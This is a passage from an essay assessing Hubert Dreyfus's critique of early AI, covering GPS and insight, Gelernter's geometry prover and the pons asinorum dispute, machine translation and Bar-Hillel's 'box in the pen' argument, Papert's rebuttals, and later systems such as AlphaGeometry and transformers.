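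GPS went on to solve the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which two groups must cross a river in a small boat, and other puzzles of similar difficulty. But in December 1962 Newell published a list of problems in organising such programs and admitted that most were "unsolved to some extent". Dreyfus praised his candour and reported that nobody had announced progress on the problems since.

### Two mismatches with a student's protocol

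Dreyfus found his evidence for insight in Newell and Simon's comparison of GPS with a student. In *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought* (1961), they asked the student to turn (R→−P)·(−R→Q) into −(−Q·P), where the dot means "and". The student applied rule 6 to both halves and got (−R∨−P)·(R∨Q).

Rule 8 has two forms, one deriving A from A·B and the other deriving B. The student used both forms together and wrote down both halves, while GPS used a separate cycle for each. Newell and Simon suggested that he might have "followed the program covertly" and reported both results together. They would have preferred GPS to do both in one cycle, and they classed the discrepancy as parallel processing. Dreyfus thought the student had more likely seen that the two halves played the same role, and so had treated them as one case. He argued that to copy the student, a program would have to recognise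 when using both forms was appropriate. That would take extra processing the student never reported, which would make the match worse.

This is weak evidence for insight. A programmer could replace the two forms with a single rule that splits A·B into both its parts. The program would not have to judge when to use both, because both results are valid and it can keep them. It would only have to store one more expression.

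The mismatch over rule 6 is more serious. The student wanted to use rule 7, which would have combined the two halves if they had shared a part, but one half contained −R and the other R. He said he should have used rule 6 only on the left, and went back to correct the earlier step. GPS also selected rule 6 at this point but applied it to the current expression. Newell and Simon thought the student had seen that using rule 6 in reverse would undo what he had just done. They admitted this implied a mechanism that GPS lacked and proposed giving the program "a little continuous hindsight about its past actions".

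Dreyfus compared this proposal to the epicycles that ancient astronomers added to save their theory of the planets. He argued that the student had grasped what rule 6 essentially does, and that a program could not imitate the student by rechecking every past step at every stage, because this would hopelessly slow it down. But the program only needs to check whether the step it is about to take reverses one it has already taken, which is very quick in a proof of a dozen steps.

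The rest of the protocol makes the episode look even less like insight. Undoing rule 6 on the right brought back the arrow, and rule 7 doesn't work on an expression with an arrow. The student discovered this when he tried rule 7, and he said he was lost. He had understood how the two uses of rule 6 were related, but not what the problem required. Dreyfus was right that the student did something GPS could not do. But Newell and Simon had already said so, and nothing in the protocol shows that the missing mechanism differed in kind from those GPS had.

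### Wertheimer's parallelogram

Wertheimer gives clearer cases in *Productive Thinking*. One class had learned to find the area of a parallelogram by dropping perpendiculars from the top corners to the base line and multiplying the base by the height. When he drew a parallelogram standing on its short side, some of the children protested that they had not been taught that yet, and others drew the usual lines and then didn't know what to do with them.

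A child of five and a half, who had been shown only how to find the area of a rectangle, did better. Looking at a parallelogram, she said that one end was no good, and then that the other was no good either. She asked for scissors, cut the slanting piece off one end and fitted it to the other, which made a rectangle. She had not memorised steps as the class had, but saw the slanted ends as one problem, with a surplus on one side that would fill the gap on the other, so she knew where to cut.

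For Wertheimer, insight means seeing this underlying structure, which then guides each step. Dreyfus adopts this idea and says that searching without such insight is "merely a blind muddling through". Wertheimer describes well what the child achieved, but he doesn't explain how her brain did it. His example therefore shows what a theory of problem solving has to account for, but leaves open whether a program could do the same.

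### Who sorts the rules?

Dreyfus's best argument concerns an improvement to GPS. In *The Processes of Creative Thinking* (1959), Newell, Shaw and Simon describe a planning method that first solves a simplified version of the problem. They divided the twelve rules into eight "essential" ones, which make large changes to an expression, and four "inessential" ones, which make small changes. The simplified version ignores connectives, minus signs and the order of the letters. Their paper in *Computers and Automation* gives the rules in full and simplified forms. In the table, ⇒ means "becomes", and some rules have a second version or also work in reverse.

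| Rule | Full form | Simplified form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A∨B ⇒ B∨A | no change |
| 2 | A→B ⇒ −B→−A | no change |
| 3 | A∨A ⇒ A | (AA) ⇒ A |
| 4 | A∨(B∨C) ⇒ (A∨B)∨C | A(BC) ⇒ (AB)C |
| 5 | A∨B ⇒ −(−A·−B) | no change |
| 6 | A→B ⇒ −A∨B | no change |
| 7 | A∨(B·C) ⇒ (A∨B)·(A∨C) | A(BC) ⇒ (AB)(AC) |
| 8 | A·B ⇒ A | (AB) ⇒ A |
| 9 | A ⇒ A∨X | A ⇒ (AX) |
| 10 | A and B ⇒ A·B | A and B ⇒ (AB) |
| 11 | A→B and A ⇒ B | (AB) and A ⇒ B |
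| 12 | A→B and B→C ⇒ A→C | (AB) and (BC) ⇒ (AC) |

Suppose the program has to turn (P→Q)·R into Q∨−P. The simplified problem is to turn ((PQ)R) into (PQ). Rule 8 does this in one step by dropping R, so the plan is to apply rule 8. In the original problem, rule 8 gives P→Q, which the program then has to turn into Q∨−P using rules 6 and 1, as before.

Planning can greatly reduce the search. If all twelve rules were available at each of the three steps, there would be 12³ = 1,728 sequences to try. With the plan, there are at most 8 for the simplified problem and 12² = 144 for the two remaining steps, or 152 in total. But the plan can also fail. The expression (P→Q)∨R has the same simplified form, but rule 8 does not apply to it, because an "or" statement does not by itself imply either of its parts.

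Dreyfus quotes the description of this method and remarks that "the actual program description begins in the second paragraph". Newell, Shaw and Simon had sorted the rules in the first paragraph, before there was any program to run. They had done the part of the work that Wertheimer called insight and left the rest to the machine. Dreyfus is right that they made the distinction and the program did not, but he is unfair to call this surreptitious, because they say openly that they made it on a "purely pragmatic" basis.

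A program could do some of this sorting. It could delete the connectives, signs and order from both sides of a rule and call the rule inessential if the two sides then matched. Similarly, Newell, Shaw and Simon gave GPS a ready-made table linking differences to rules, but thought it would not be difficult to write a program that worked out the table. Someone would still have to decide to ignore connectives, signs and order. The whole method depends on that decision, and Dreyfus's objection applies to it.

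### Does every planner need another planner?

For logic problems, planning only saves time. Dreyfus argues that everyday problems require it, because there is no limit to the facts that might be relevant and so no way, even in principle, to try every combination. Simon's group hoped to have GPS work on the problem of improving itself, and Newell and Simon (1959) had already written about learning in *A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver*. Dreyfus saw a regress in this approach. A second program that writes plans for the first has to distinguish essential facts and rules from inessential ones, so it also needs a plan, which a third program has to write. The series never ends unless a programmer makes the distinction himself.

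Dreyfus argues that people escape the regress because their sense of what is essential comes from their needs, which are often vague at first. A person feels that something is unsatisfactory and discovers what they needed only when they find what removes the feeling. A program that requires an exact goal at the start cannot work this way.

Dreyfus's regress argument applies to people as well as computers. He says that one must be able to distinguish the essential from the inessential before one can learn from experience. If so, people cannot have learned to do this from experience. Either they are born with the ability, in which case evolution produced it without a planner, or they start with a cruder version and improve it, in which case learning can begin without the full ability. In both cases, a process that could not make the distinction produced the ability to make it, and Dreyfus gives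 no reason why a computer could not run such a process.

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert replied that a person recognises what is essential only if he has the relevant knowledge and some simpler analytic skills. The early programs had almost no knowledge. Papert asked whether they did badly because they were computers or because they were ignorant. He proposed comparing a theorem-proving program with a high-school sophomore and said the computer would win. He reports no such contest, and the comparison leaves out how the program got its knowledge. GPS's programmers had supplied its knowledge, which was Dreyfus's complaint. To answer him fully, a program would have to learn for itself what is relevant.

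Later programs did for themselves the kind of sorting the GPS programmers did by hand. Craig Knoblock's *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (1994) describes one called ALPINE. It analyses the rules of a problem and ranks one condition above another if the lower one can be dealt with later without disturbing the higher. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. ALPINE ranks the largest disc first, because moving the smaller ones afterwards need not disturb it. ALPINE uses a fixed procedure to rank conditions and needs no higher program to plan for it.

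A neural network can start with even less. After each error, a learning rule changes the network's connections slightly to make that error smaller. Features that help produce the right answer gain influence, and the others lose it. The rule doesn't specify in advance which features will help. This is how AlphaZero learned which chess moves to examine.

Learning what is relevant therefore stops the regress as Dreyfus stated it, because the series of planners ends in a procedure that does not have to tell the essential from the inessential. But a person still chooses the measure of success, such as a won game or a valid proof. Dreyfus's remark about needs still applies to problems for which nobody can yet say what would count as a solution, because the procedure would have no score to learn from.

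### Insight as a new description of the problem

ALPINE and GPS both start from a problem description that a person supplies. The child in Wertheimer's example changed the description, from a slanted figure to a rectangle with one piece in the wrong place. Researchers in Newell and Simon's tradition later also tried to explain such changes.

Newell returned to the gestaltists in *Duncker on Thinking* (1985). Karl Duncker, a student of Wertheimer and Köhler, had asked people to think aloud about how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. They first proposed something general, such as weakening the rays on their way through the body, and then looked for a way to do it. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Newell thought this reasoning closely resembled means-ends analysis. It does,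 but only in how people work out a proposal once they have it. Duncker also found that people often fail to see that a box holding tacks could serve as a shelf for a candle. GPS had no counterpart to this, because its programmers fixed the possible uses of every object at the start.

Craig Kaplan and Simon studied the change of description itself in *In Search of Insight* (1990). Their puzzle removes two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard, leaving 62 squares, and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover it, each lying on two adjacent squares. There are far too many layouts to settle the question by trying them. The answer comes quickly to anyone who thinks about colours. Every domino covers one black and one white square, but the missing corners have the same colour, so the dominoes cannot cover the remaining 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

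Kaplan and Simon gave people boards that were blank, coloured, or marked with the words "bread" and "butter" on alternating squares. People with the bread-and-butter board found the solution faster than those with the blank one. Many had noticed that whatever they tried, the two squares left over were always of the same type. Kaplan and Simon concluded that insight is also a search, but through possible descriptions of a problem, and that looking for what stays the same from one failure to the next is a useful heuristic for it.

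This partly answers Dreyfus, since it gives a mechanism for something he thought had none, but it doesn't explain how the solver finds the feature that matters. Many things stay the same from one failed layout to the next, including the number of dominoes and the shape of the board. The words on the squares helped by making the relevant feature easier to notice. AI researchers knew of the difficulty. John McCarthy, who had organised the field's founding meeting at Dartmouth College, offered the same puzzle in 1964 as a "tough nut" for proof programs. In 2004 Michael Alekhnovich proved that the shortest proof by resolution, a standard method of machine proof, grows exponentially with the size of the board. A program limited to resolution can therefore be logical and still fail unless a person or another program redescribes the problem.

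The research that Newell and Simon began has not produced a complete theory of such changes. Ohlsson's (2012) retrospective on the field uses the heading "A Theory Yet to be Achieved".

### The pons asinorum affair

A dispute over a geometry proof shows how hard it is to tell from the result whether someone has had an insight. In a review of *Computers and Thought*, the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby announced that a program by Herbert Gelernter had discovered a new proof of the *pons asinorum*, or bridge of asses. This is the theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The usual school proof draws a line from the top of the triangle to its base, which makes two triangles to compare. The new proof needs no extra line. Call the triangle ABC, with AB equal to AC:

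1. AB equals AC, the angle at A equals itself, and AC equals AB.
2. Triangle ABC is therefore congruent to triangle ACB, which is the same triangle read the other way round.
3. So the angle at B equals the angle at C.

Ashby wrote that the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for two thousand years and that it settled forever whether a machine could produce something new. Dreyfus found that the proof goes back to Pappus, around AD 300. He contrasted Ashby's excitement with "the antiquity and triviality of this proof" and concluded that the important theorem Simon had promised was still a long way off.

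Papert gives the history in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. At Dartmouth in 1956, Minsky proposed simple rules for proving theorems in geometry. Before anyone had written a program, he and others tried the rules by hand on the *pons asinorum*, and to everyone's surprise the elegant proof came out. As people retold the story, it changed from Minsky's rules suggesting a proof to a program generating one, and finally to a computer inventing it. Gelernter did use Minsky's rules in his own program, but according to Papert, Gelernter's papers never mention the theorem.

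Dreyfus had listed Gelernter's papers in his bibliography but still credited the machine with this proof. He had also left out Ashby's remark that the proof takes about three lines, so readers could think Ashby had presented it as difficult. Papert was right on both points. But Dreyfus was right about the age of the proof, and Ashby's claim was even more wrong than Dreyfus realised, because no computer had found the proof.

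Treating one triangle as two looks like the kind of restructuring Wertheimer admired, and Minsky's rules produced it easily. A natural rule for proving two angles equal is to look for congruent triangles that contain them, and it doesn't require the triangles to be different. People assume they must be, so they draw a line to make a second one. Because the rules lacked this assumption, following them gave the same result as an insight would. The case is suggestive but isn't a clean experiment, since the people who carried out the steps may have used more judgement than the rules contained.

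Gelernter's program proved harder theorems than this one. Papert's example concerns a trapezoid, a four-sided figure with two parallel sides. The program proved that the line joining the midpoints of the diagonals, when extended to meet a side, cuts that side in half. Papert thought some high-school students would envy the program's skill.

### Theorem proving after Gelernter's forecast

Gelernter wrote in 1960 that few experts would deny that machines would be "proving interesting theorems in number theory three years hence". They were not doing so in 1963, and Dreyfus correctly called Gelernter's claim the field's first prediction short-range enough for events to have discredited it completely.

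In 1996, William McCune's program EQP became the first to settle a well-known open problem by its own search. It proved that every Robbins algebra is a Boolean algebra, a conjecture in the algebra of logic that mathematicians had failed to prove since the 1930s. The successful search took about eight days. McCune chose the settings, but EQP found the steps of the proof. If this theorem counts as important, a digital computer fulfilled Simon's second prediction about thirty years late.

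Geometry programs got much better when they learned what to add to a diagram. Trieu Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Olympiad Geometry Without Human Demonstrations*, combined two programs in a system called AlphaGeometry. One uses fixed rules to derive everything that follows from the diagram. The other is a language model, a neural network that predicts the next symbols in a sequence. When the first program can't solve the problem, the model proposes an extra point or line, and the first program tries again. Trinh and colleagues trained the model on about 100 million computer-generated theorems and proofs. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the previous best program solved 10.

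AlphaGeometry divides the work much as GPS's planning method did, but its choice of what to add comes from training instead of a programmer's list. Trinh and colleagues illustrate the system with the *pons asinorum*. The model adds the midpoint of the base, as in the usual school proof, and the deduction program completes the proof. The result is less elegant than the proof Minsky's rules gave.

In July 2024 DeepMind announced that AlphaProof, which it had trained much as it trained AlphaZero, had solved three of that year's six Olympiad problems, two in algebra and one in number theory. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and people had first translated the problems into Lean by hand. At the 2025 Olympiad, language models from DeepMind and the AI company OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, working from their ordinary wording.

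## Language: understanding words in context

Very few programs in 1965 could read a problem worded in ordinary language. Machine translation was the largest effort to make computers handle such language. Dreyfus wrote that, of the four fields he examined, it had seen the earliest success, the most expensive research and "the most unequivocal failure".

### Machine translation up to 1966

The early success in translation was the mechanical dictionary, first produced by Anthony Oettinger of Harvard in 1954. It replaced each word of a Russian text with English equivalents, independently of the other words. Over the next ten years, five US government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research, a figure Dreyfus took from See's *Mechanical Translation and Related Language Research* (1964).

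By then Oettinger had become one of the field's critics. Oettinger (1963) wrote that "over-zealous propagandists" had planted the idea of fully automatic, high-quality translation, and that it had "blossomed like a vigorous weed". Dreyfus reports that Oettinger thought two major problems remained unsolved: choosing the right equivalent for a word from its context, and finding the one grammatical structure that human readers see in a sentence. Programs that analysed grammar found far more possible structures than anyone had expected. Such a program could parse "time flies like an arrow" as an order to time some flies, or as a remark about what insects called time flies enjoy. Oettinger's laboratory dropped its work on Russian and concentrated on English grammar.

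The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) of the National Academy of Sciences soon reached a similar verdict. According to its report *Language and Machines* (1966), nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine without human help, and such translation was not "in immediate prospect". When a project at Georgetown University tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, people had to correct the output. The corrected translations took slightly longer to produce than ordinary human translations and cost more. In a test with physics papers, readers of uncorrected machine translations were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower.

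The committee printed the output of four systems that had translated the same Russian article on space biology. In one version, cells of different tissues became "cages of different fabrics". In another, guinea pigs became "maritime piglets". The Russian word for a cell also means a cage, and the word for tissue also means fabric, so the program had chosen real dictionary meanings that were wrong in this context. The committee also pointed out that the output of a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown and IBM, which used simple or selected sentences, was more readable than the output of systems ten years later.

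ALPAC put total government spending at $19.8 million, somewhat more than Dreyfus's figure. Nelson (1967) found that only a small number of American institutions still had translation projects after ALPAC's report. Dreyfus probably had little to do with this, since the committee's chairman dated his covering letter August 1965, four months before RAND issued Dreyfus's paper. The committee's support for Dreyfus is also not entirely independent, because Oettinger was one of its members.

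### The box in the pen

Dreyfus took his main example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University who had worked on machine translation in its first years. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) described a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." If "pen" can mean only a writing pen or a playpen, an English reader chooses the playpen at once. A translator into French has to make the same choice, because French uses different words for the two.

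To choose correctly, the reader needs to know roughly how big these things are, because a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen. The story doesn't include this information. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped to start research on machine translation, had suggested that a program could work out the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this was true only of an intelligent reader, who supplies what the text leaves out. A program might read the whole book and still not find the size of a toy box.

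He also considered programs that look for related words nearby. In "The pen was in the inkstand", the inkstand correctly suggests a writing pen. But the same program would wrongly choose a writing pen in "The inkstand was in the pen".

Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could work out the meaning of "pen" in the story. He knew that a programmer could add a special rule for it, but he expected the rule to fail on the next example. When colleagues suggested giving the machine the necessary knowledge, he answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". People know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them rather than storing them all.

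The example of the chairs doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A program that stores the number eight and can compare numbers has all of these facts too. Bar-Hillel admitted that one could imagine a machine making the same inferences. His real objection was that nobody had a serious proposal for getting it to make them in the same circumstances as a person. This was true of research in 1960, but a future program could change it.

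Dreyfus quotes the remark about infinity but leaves out the example of the chairs. He adds that even if the facts were finite and a machine could store them all, it could not search such a long list. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert objects that Dreyfus writes as if a computer could search a list only item by item. If the list is in alphabetical order, a program can check the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain the word, and repeat. It needs about thirty checks to find one word among a billion.

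Papert's reply works if the program has already identified which entry it needs. In Bar-Hillel's story, the program can easily look up the size of a box once it has picked out size, rather than colour or price, as the relevant fact. Papert admitted that almost nothing was known about a related problem, how quickly a computer could search a long list for the items most similar to a given one.

Bar-Hillel concluded that as long as sentences like his sometimes occurred, a person would have to check the output, even though a given scientific article might contain none. He therefore recommended designing systems in which people and machines shared the work. He also warned against judging progress by the number of ambiguities a program had removed. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settled all but four of the words and left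 three choices for each of those, only 3⁴ = 81 renderings would remain. Most of the work would seem to be done, but he expected the rest to take many times the effort.

Margaret Masterman of the Cambridge Language Research Unit had already answered an earlier version of Bar-Hillel's argument. Masterman (1959), in *Fictitious Sentences in Language*, reported that English speakers did not understand the sentence about the pen when they heard it. She wanted counterexamples to come from real texts, with the surrounding paragraphs included, which was reasonable because Bar-Hillel had made up his example and did not know how often such sentences occurred. Her solution is less convincing. She wrote a longer story in which things keep ending up "in the pen", and proposed that the program find such repeated phrases and translate them the same way each time. But her story also contains the word "play-pen",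 which gives the program the information Bar-Hillel had left out.

### Ambiguity tolerance

Dreyfus accepted Bar-Hillel's argument but thought a shortage of facts was only part of the problem. Even with a manageable number of clues, a program would need strict rules for getting from the clues to a meaning, and he argued that people do not follow such rules when they use language.

Dreyfus's example is the phrase "stand near me". It may mean "press up against me" when said to a child in a crowd, and "stand one mile away" when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, where the atomic bomb was developed. Even in the crowd, the phrase does not specify an exact distance, but the child knows what to do because the speaker's purpose makes it exact enough. Dreyfus called this ability to understand a phrase without removing all its ambiguity "ambiguity tolerance".

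Fringe consciousness makes a listener aware of clues too numerous to list. Insight lets him ignore the readings that do not matter, and ambiguity tolerance lets him deal with those that remain.

"Pen" and "near" raise different difficulties. "Pen" has separate meanings, and a translator into French has to pick one. "Near" has one meaning with vague limits, and a translation program can often leave such vagueness unresolved. The French *près de moi*, for example, is about as vague as "near me". The problem is harder for a robot that has to obey the instruction, since it must stop somewhere. But any of a range of distances would do, so the robot can stop well within the limits of "near" without finding exactly where they are.

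Papert had pointed out that a chess program can also settle for a rough estimate of danger. Dreyfus's contrast with human players therefore holds only if those players never misjudge how much precision they need, and Papert saw no reason to believe that. He used the term "superhuman human fallacy" for describing people as more capable than they are and then faulting machines for falling short.

Dreyfus quotes Wittgenstein to show that language does not follow strict rules. Wittgenstein wrote that we cannot draw clear boundaries around our concepts because they have no real definitions. Thinking that concepts must have definitions, he wrote, is like thinking that children playing with a ball are always playing a game "according to strict rules". This is a good argument against storing a definition for every word and expecting a program to apply it.

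A program might still use words as people do, because its rules need not be about words. Papert imagines a sealed computer that sorts cubes into two stacks. People watching it might find approximate descriptions of how it decides but never the exact criterion. The computer would still be following its instructions precisely, but they would be about things like moving numbers in memory, and none would resemble a definition of the cubes that belong in the left stack.

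The other side of the debate had also used Wittgenstein's ideas. Masterman, who had attended his lectures, accused Bar-Hillel of relying on an older philosophy that treated language as a system of formal logic. She took from Wittgenstein's later work the view that a language is "primarily a totality of contexts, not of sentences or words". She argued that a program should therefore compare the contexts in which people use a word, and she thought a computer could do this.

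### Learning what a word means

Bar-Hillel did not believe that machines would consistently produce high-quality translations unless they could learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word". Dreyfus agreed that a machine would have to learn about the world. But he denied that learning would solve the problem, because he thought learning a language already required the abilities that computers lacked.

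His argument comes from Wittgenstein's discussion of teaching a word by pointing. An adult points at a table and says "brown". The child may think the word means the table's colour, size or shape, the kind of object it is, or its name. The adult can explain that he means the colour, but only if the child already knows some language. Wittgenstein answers that the child and the adult already take part in a shared form of life. They share some goals and interests, and what they are doing helps to show what the word means. If they are sorting blocks by colour, "brown" probably doesn't name a shape.

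The only successful language-learning program Dreyfus knew of was Edward Feigenbaum's EPAM. It simulated how people memorise pairs of nonsense syllables, such as learning to expect "JIR" after "DAX". Dreyfus objected that red and green lights would have worked just as well as the syllables. Psychologists had chosen nonsense syllables to keep meaning out of the experiment, so a program that learned them was not learning language. He was right about EPAM, but the limits of one program are little evidence of what other learning programs could do.

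The argument from pointing shows only that a single example cannot fix the meaning of a word, but children hear a word many times. If adults say "brown" of a table, a shoe and a bear, the child can rule out size, shape and kind of object. He must already be able to notice colour and compare it across examples, but this is much less than already sharing an adult's goals.

### The circularity argument

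In Part III, Dreyfus argues that a digital computer cannot understand words in context even in principle. The argument has five steps:

1. The meaning of a word depends on its context.
2. The meaning of the context depends on the words in it, including that one.
3. A digital computer can work only with completely determinate information.
4. So before it can determine the meaning of any one word, it has to determine the meanings of all the others.
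5. The same is true of each of the others, so it can never begin.

Dreyfus describes a circle in which "every word must be made determinate before any word can be made determinate". People avoid it because they can leave all the meanings somewhat open and settle them only as far as they need to. A computer, he says, "by definition lacks this ambiguity tolerance".

Papert answered with a pair of equations:

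x + y = 101
x − y = 99

By the same reasoning, nobody could solve these equations, because finding x requires y and finding y requires x. But we can add the equations without knowing either value, which gives 2x = 200, so x = 100, and the first equation then gives y = 1. At the start, the value of "x" is unknown, but "x" is completely determinate as a symbol, which is all a computer needs to work with it. Papert said that Dreyfus was punning on "determinate". Step 3 is true of symbols but false of what they stand for, so step 4 does not follow.

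In 1967 Dreyfus restated the difficulty, finding it hard to imagine how a computer could use "an underdetermined expectation of the whole" to determine the parts. Papert replied that every good two-pass assembler does this. An assembler is a program that turns a programmer's instructions into the numerical code a machine runs. Suppose the first instruction is "jump to FINISH", and FINISH is a label attached to the fifth instruction. When the assembler reads the first line, it has not yet reached FINISH, so on its first pass it leaves the jump incomplete and records the position of every label. On its second pass it fills in "jump to 5". The first pass produces a partial description of the whole program, which the assembler then uses to complete the individual instructions.

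Papert answered the similar loop over danger in chess with recursive definition, which also breaks a circle. He called Dreyfus's mistake the "unthinkable fallacy", which means declaring a procedure impossible only because one cannot think how to carry it out.

The same approach works on words. In "The crane dipped its bill", the crane may be a bird or a machine, and the bill may be a beak or an invoice. A program can list the four combinations and choose the most plausible, a bird with a beak, without settling either word first, so there is no vicious circle. Listing combinations takes a lot of computation, since twenty words with two meanings each have about a million. This is the familiar problem of exponential growth, and a program can reduce it by ruling out impossible pairs early.

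Papert's replies therefore refute the claim that mutual dependence alone stops a computer, but they do not show how to choose between the combinations. His equations contain everything needed to solve them, whereas the fact that birds have beaks is not in the sentence about the crane, and the size of a toy box is not in Bar-Hillel's story. Some other sentence might depend on what things cost, who owns them or what day it is, and nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter. Dreyfus makes the same point about betting on horses. This objection is much stronger than the one about the circle, and solving equations does not answer it.

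Papert acknowledged that ambiguity was a serious practical difficulty for programs that had to follow speech, see objects or extract meaning from texts, but wrote that "everyone knows this without Dreyfus". He complained that Dreyfus had ignored the people working on it, several of them within ten miles of his office.

### Bobrow's algebra program

In 1964, Daniel Bobrow finished a program at MIT called STUDENT, which solved algebra problems stated in English. In one problem, the number of customers Tom gets is twice the square of 20 percent of the number of advertisements he runs, and he runs 45 advertisements. STUDENT had to find the number of customers.

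STUDENT looked for words it could turn into arithmetic. "Is" became an equals sign and "twice" became multiplication by two. When it had no rule for a phrase, such as "the number of customers Tom gets", it treated the whole phrase as the name of an unknown, so it needed no information about what a customer is. This gave it two equations, C = 2 × (0.2 × A)² and A = 45. Twenty percent of 45 is 9, the square of 9 is 81, and twice 81 is 162.

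Papert said that the program could understand English because it was built on the expectation that every story would describe an algebraic relationship. This loose expectation about the whole text helped determine how the program interpreted its parts, which Dreyfus had found hard to imagine in a computer. The program is therefore a successful counterexample to what Dreyfus had written.

But Bobrow supplied the expectation, and STUDENT had no way to drop it when it did not fit. Bobrow himself pointed out that the program would misread "the number of times I went to the movies", because it always treated "times" as multiplication. This is the same problem as Bar-Hillel's "pen" example. STUDENT did well because Bobrow had chosen a kind of text in which very few facts about the world matter, so its success is weak evidence about texts in which any fact might matter.

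### Translation learned from text

Later researchers made much more progress when they stopped writing the rules themselves. In the late 1980s Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM began to estimate translations statistically from the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. Neural networks have since replaced these statistical methods. The transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, came out of translation research. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French.

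A transformer handles the mutual dependence of words in a way that Papert would have recognised. It represents each word as a list of numbers, and at first the list for "pen" is the same in every sentence. The network then revises the lists in steps, and at each step the list for one word can take in information from the others. "Toy" and "box" can shift the list for "pen" towards the meaning "playpen" while "pen" changes the list for "box". The numbers are exact throughout, but the meaning they represent may stay undecided until late in the process. The network learns to make these revisions, without hand-written rules, by adjusting its connections to predict words in very large amounts of text.

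Current language models correctly interpret "The box was in the pen". This alone proves little, because the sentence is famous and probably appears many times in their training text. Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern (2012) proposed a better test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. One of its sentences is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" means the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. As with Bar-Hillel's inkstand, a small change in wording changes the answer, and the reader has to know how containers work. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that a language model had solved 90 percent of a standard set of these problems, after extra training on thousands of similar ones.

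General-purpose language models now translate better than systems built only to translate. Daniel Deutsch and colleagues (2025) compared the two on translation from English into 55 languages and dialects. Language models scored highest in all 55, although the scores came from automatic measures, which are less reliable than human judges. Tom Kocmi and colleagues (2025) used human judges and chose difficult texts for that year's Conference on Machine Translation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, was in the leading group for most of the language pairs they judged, and stronger models have come out since.

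Bar-Hillel was therefore wrong that no imaginable program could understand his sentence, but he was right that a translating machine would have to learn. Language models also got around his objection to the encyclopedia. A network can learn that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens from what people write about boxes and pens, so nobody had to record the fact for it. It does not store the fact as an entry in a list that it must search. Masterman's idea that a machine could learn about words by comparing their contexts has held up better than the translation methods she built on it.

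The result is stronger evidence against Dreyfus. He had said that learning could not get around the problem, but these models learned to use words in context without first being given the abilities he thought learning required. A defender could correctly reply that the models benefit indirectly from a shared form of life, because people who share one wrote the text they learn from. But the defender would then be conceding that a digital computer can acquire much of the skill from text.

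Dreyfus's criticism of written rules has held up much better, because the progress came from a method that did not depend on such rules. He had praised the mathematician Claude Shannon for suggesting that translation might need a new type of computer that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" instead of sequential operations on ten-digit numbers. Language models work with patterns and similarities, but they do so using arithmetic on digital computers.

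## Perception: seeing wholes versus checking lists of features

Shannon had mentioned pattern recognition, along with translation, as a problem that might need a new type of computer. Recognising a pattern means treating different things as the same, such as two people's handwritten As or one face on two days. Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) listed it among the five main problem areas of AI. Dreyfus relied most heavily on gestalt psychology in his discussion of pattern recognition.

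### What the gestalt psychologists found

Wertheimer described the main rules of grouping in a 1923 paper. He begins at a window, where he sees a house, trees and sky, although a theorist might count 327 brightnesses and shades of colour. He then shows readers a row of evenly spaced dots, which look like a single row. If each dot moves closer to one of its neighbours, the dots look like pairs, and it becomes hard to pair them across the wider gaps instead. Dots of the same colour also tend to group, and where two curved lines cross, each seems to continue smoothly instead of turning back. The pairs depend on the distances between dots, so nobody could predict them by studying one dot. A program can measure distances too, so this kind of grouping is not in itself an obstacle to a computer.

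The Danish psychologist Edgar Rubin published his study of figure and ground in 1915. His best-known drawing looks like either a white vase or two black faces in profile. The edge between black and white belongs to whichever is seen as the figure, so when people see the vase, the black seems to continue behind it. Rubin also showed people meaningless shapes and later tested their memory. They often failed to recognise a shape if they now saw the other side of its edge as the figure.

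A part can also look different because of the whole it belongs to. In 1924, at Wertheimer's suggestion, Wilhelm Benary placed two identical grey triangles on a drawing of a black cross, one inside an arm of the cross and the other in the white corner between two arms. The triangle that seems to belong to the cross looks lighter. Contrast with the immediate surroundings cannot explain this, because each triangle borders black on two sides and white on the third.

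Psychologists still accept these effects, but later evidence counted against the gestaltists' explanation of them. Köhler proposed that electrical fields spread across the brain and settle into organised wholes. Karl Lashley and colleagues (1951) laid strips of gold foil on a monkey's visual cortex, which should have disrupted any such fields, but the monkey could still tell shapes apart. The effects therefore show what perception does, but they don't show that it works by a global process that nobody could break into steps, as Dreyfus's argument required.

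### Recognition programs around 1963

The simplest recognition programs compared a letter with a stored template for each letter of the alphabet and chose the template that overlapped it most. Most of these programs first centred the letter and adjusted its size. The method worked for uniform type, but a slanted handwritten A could overlap the template for R better than the template for A.

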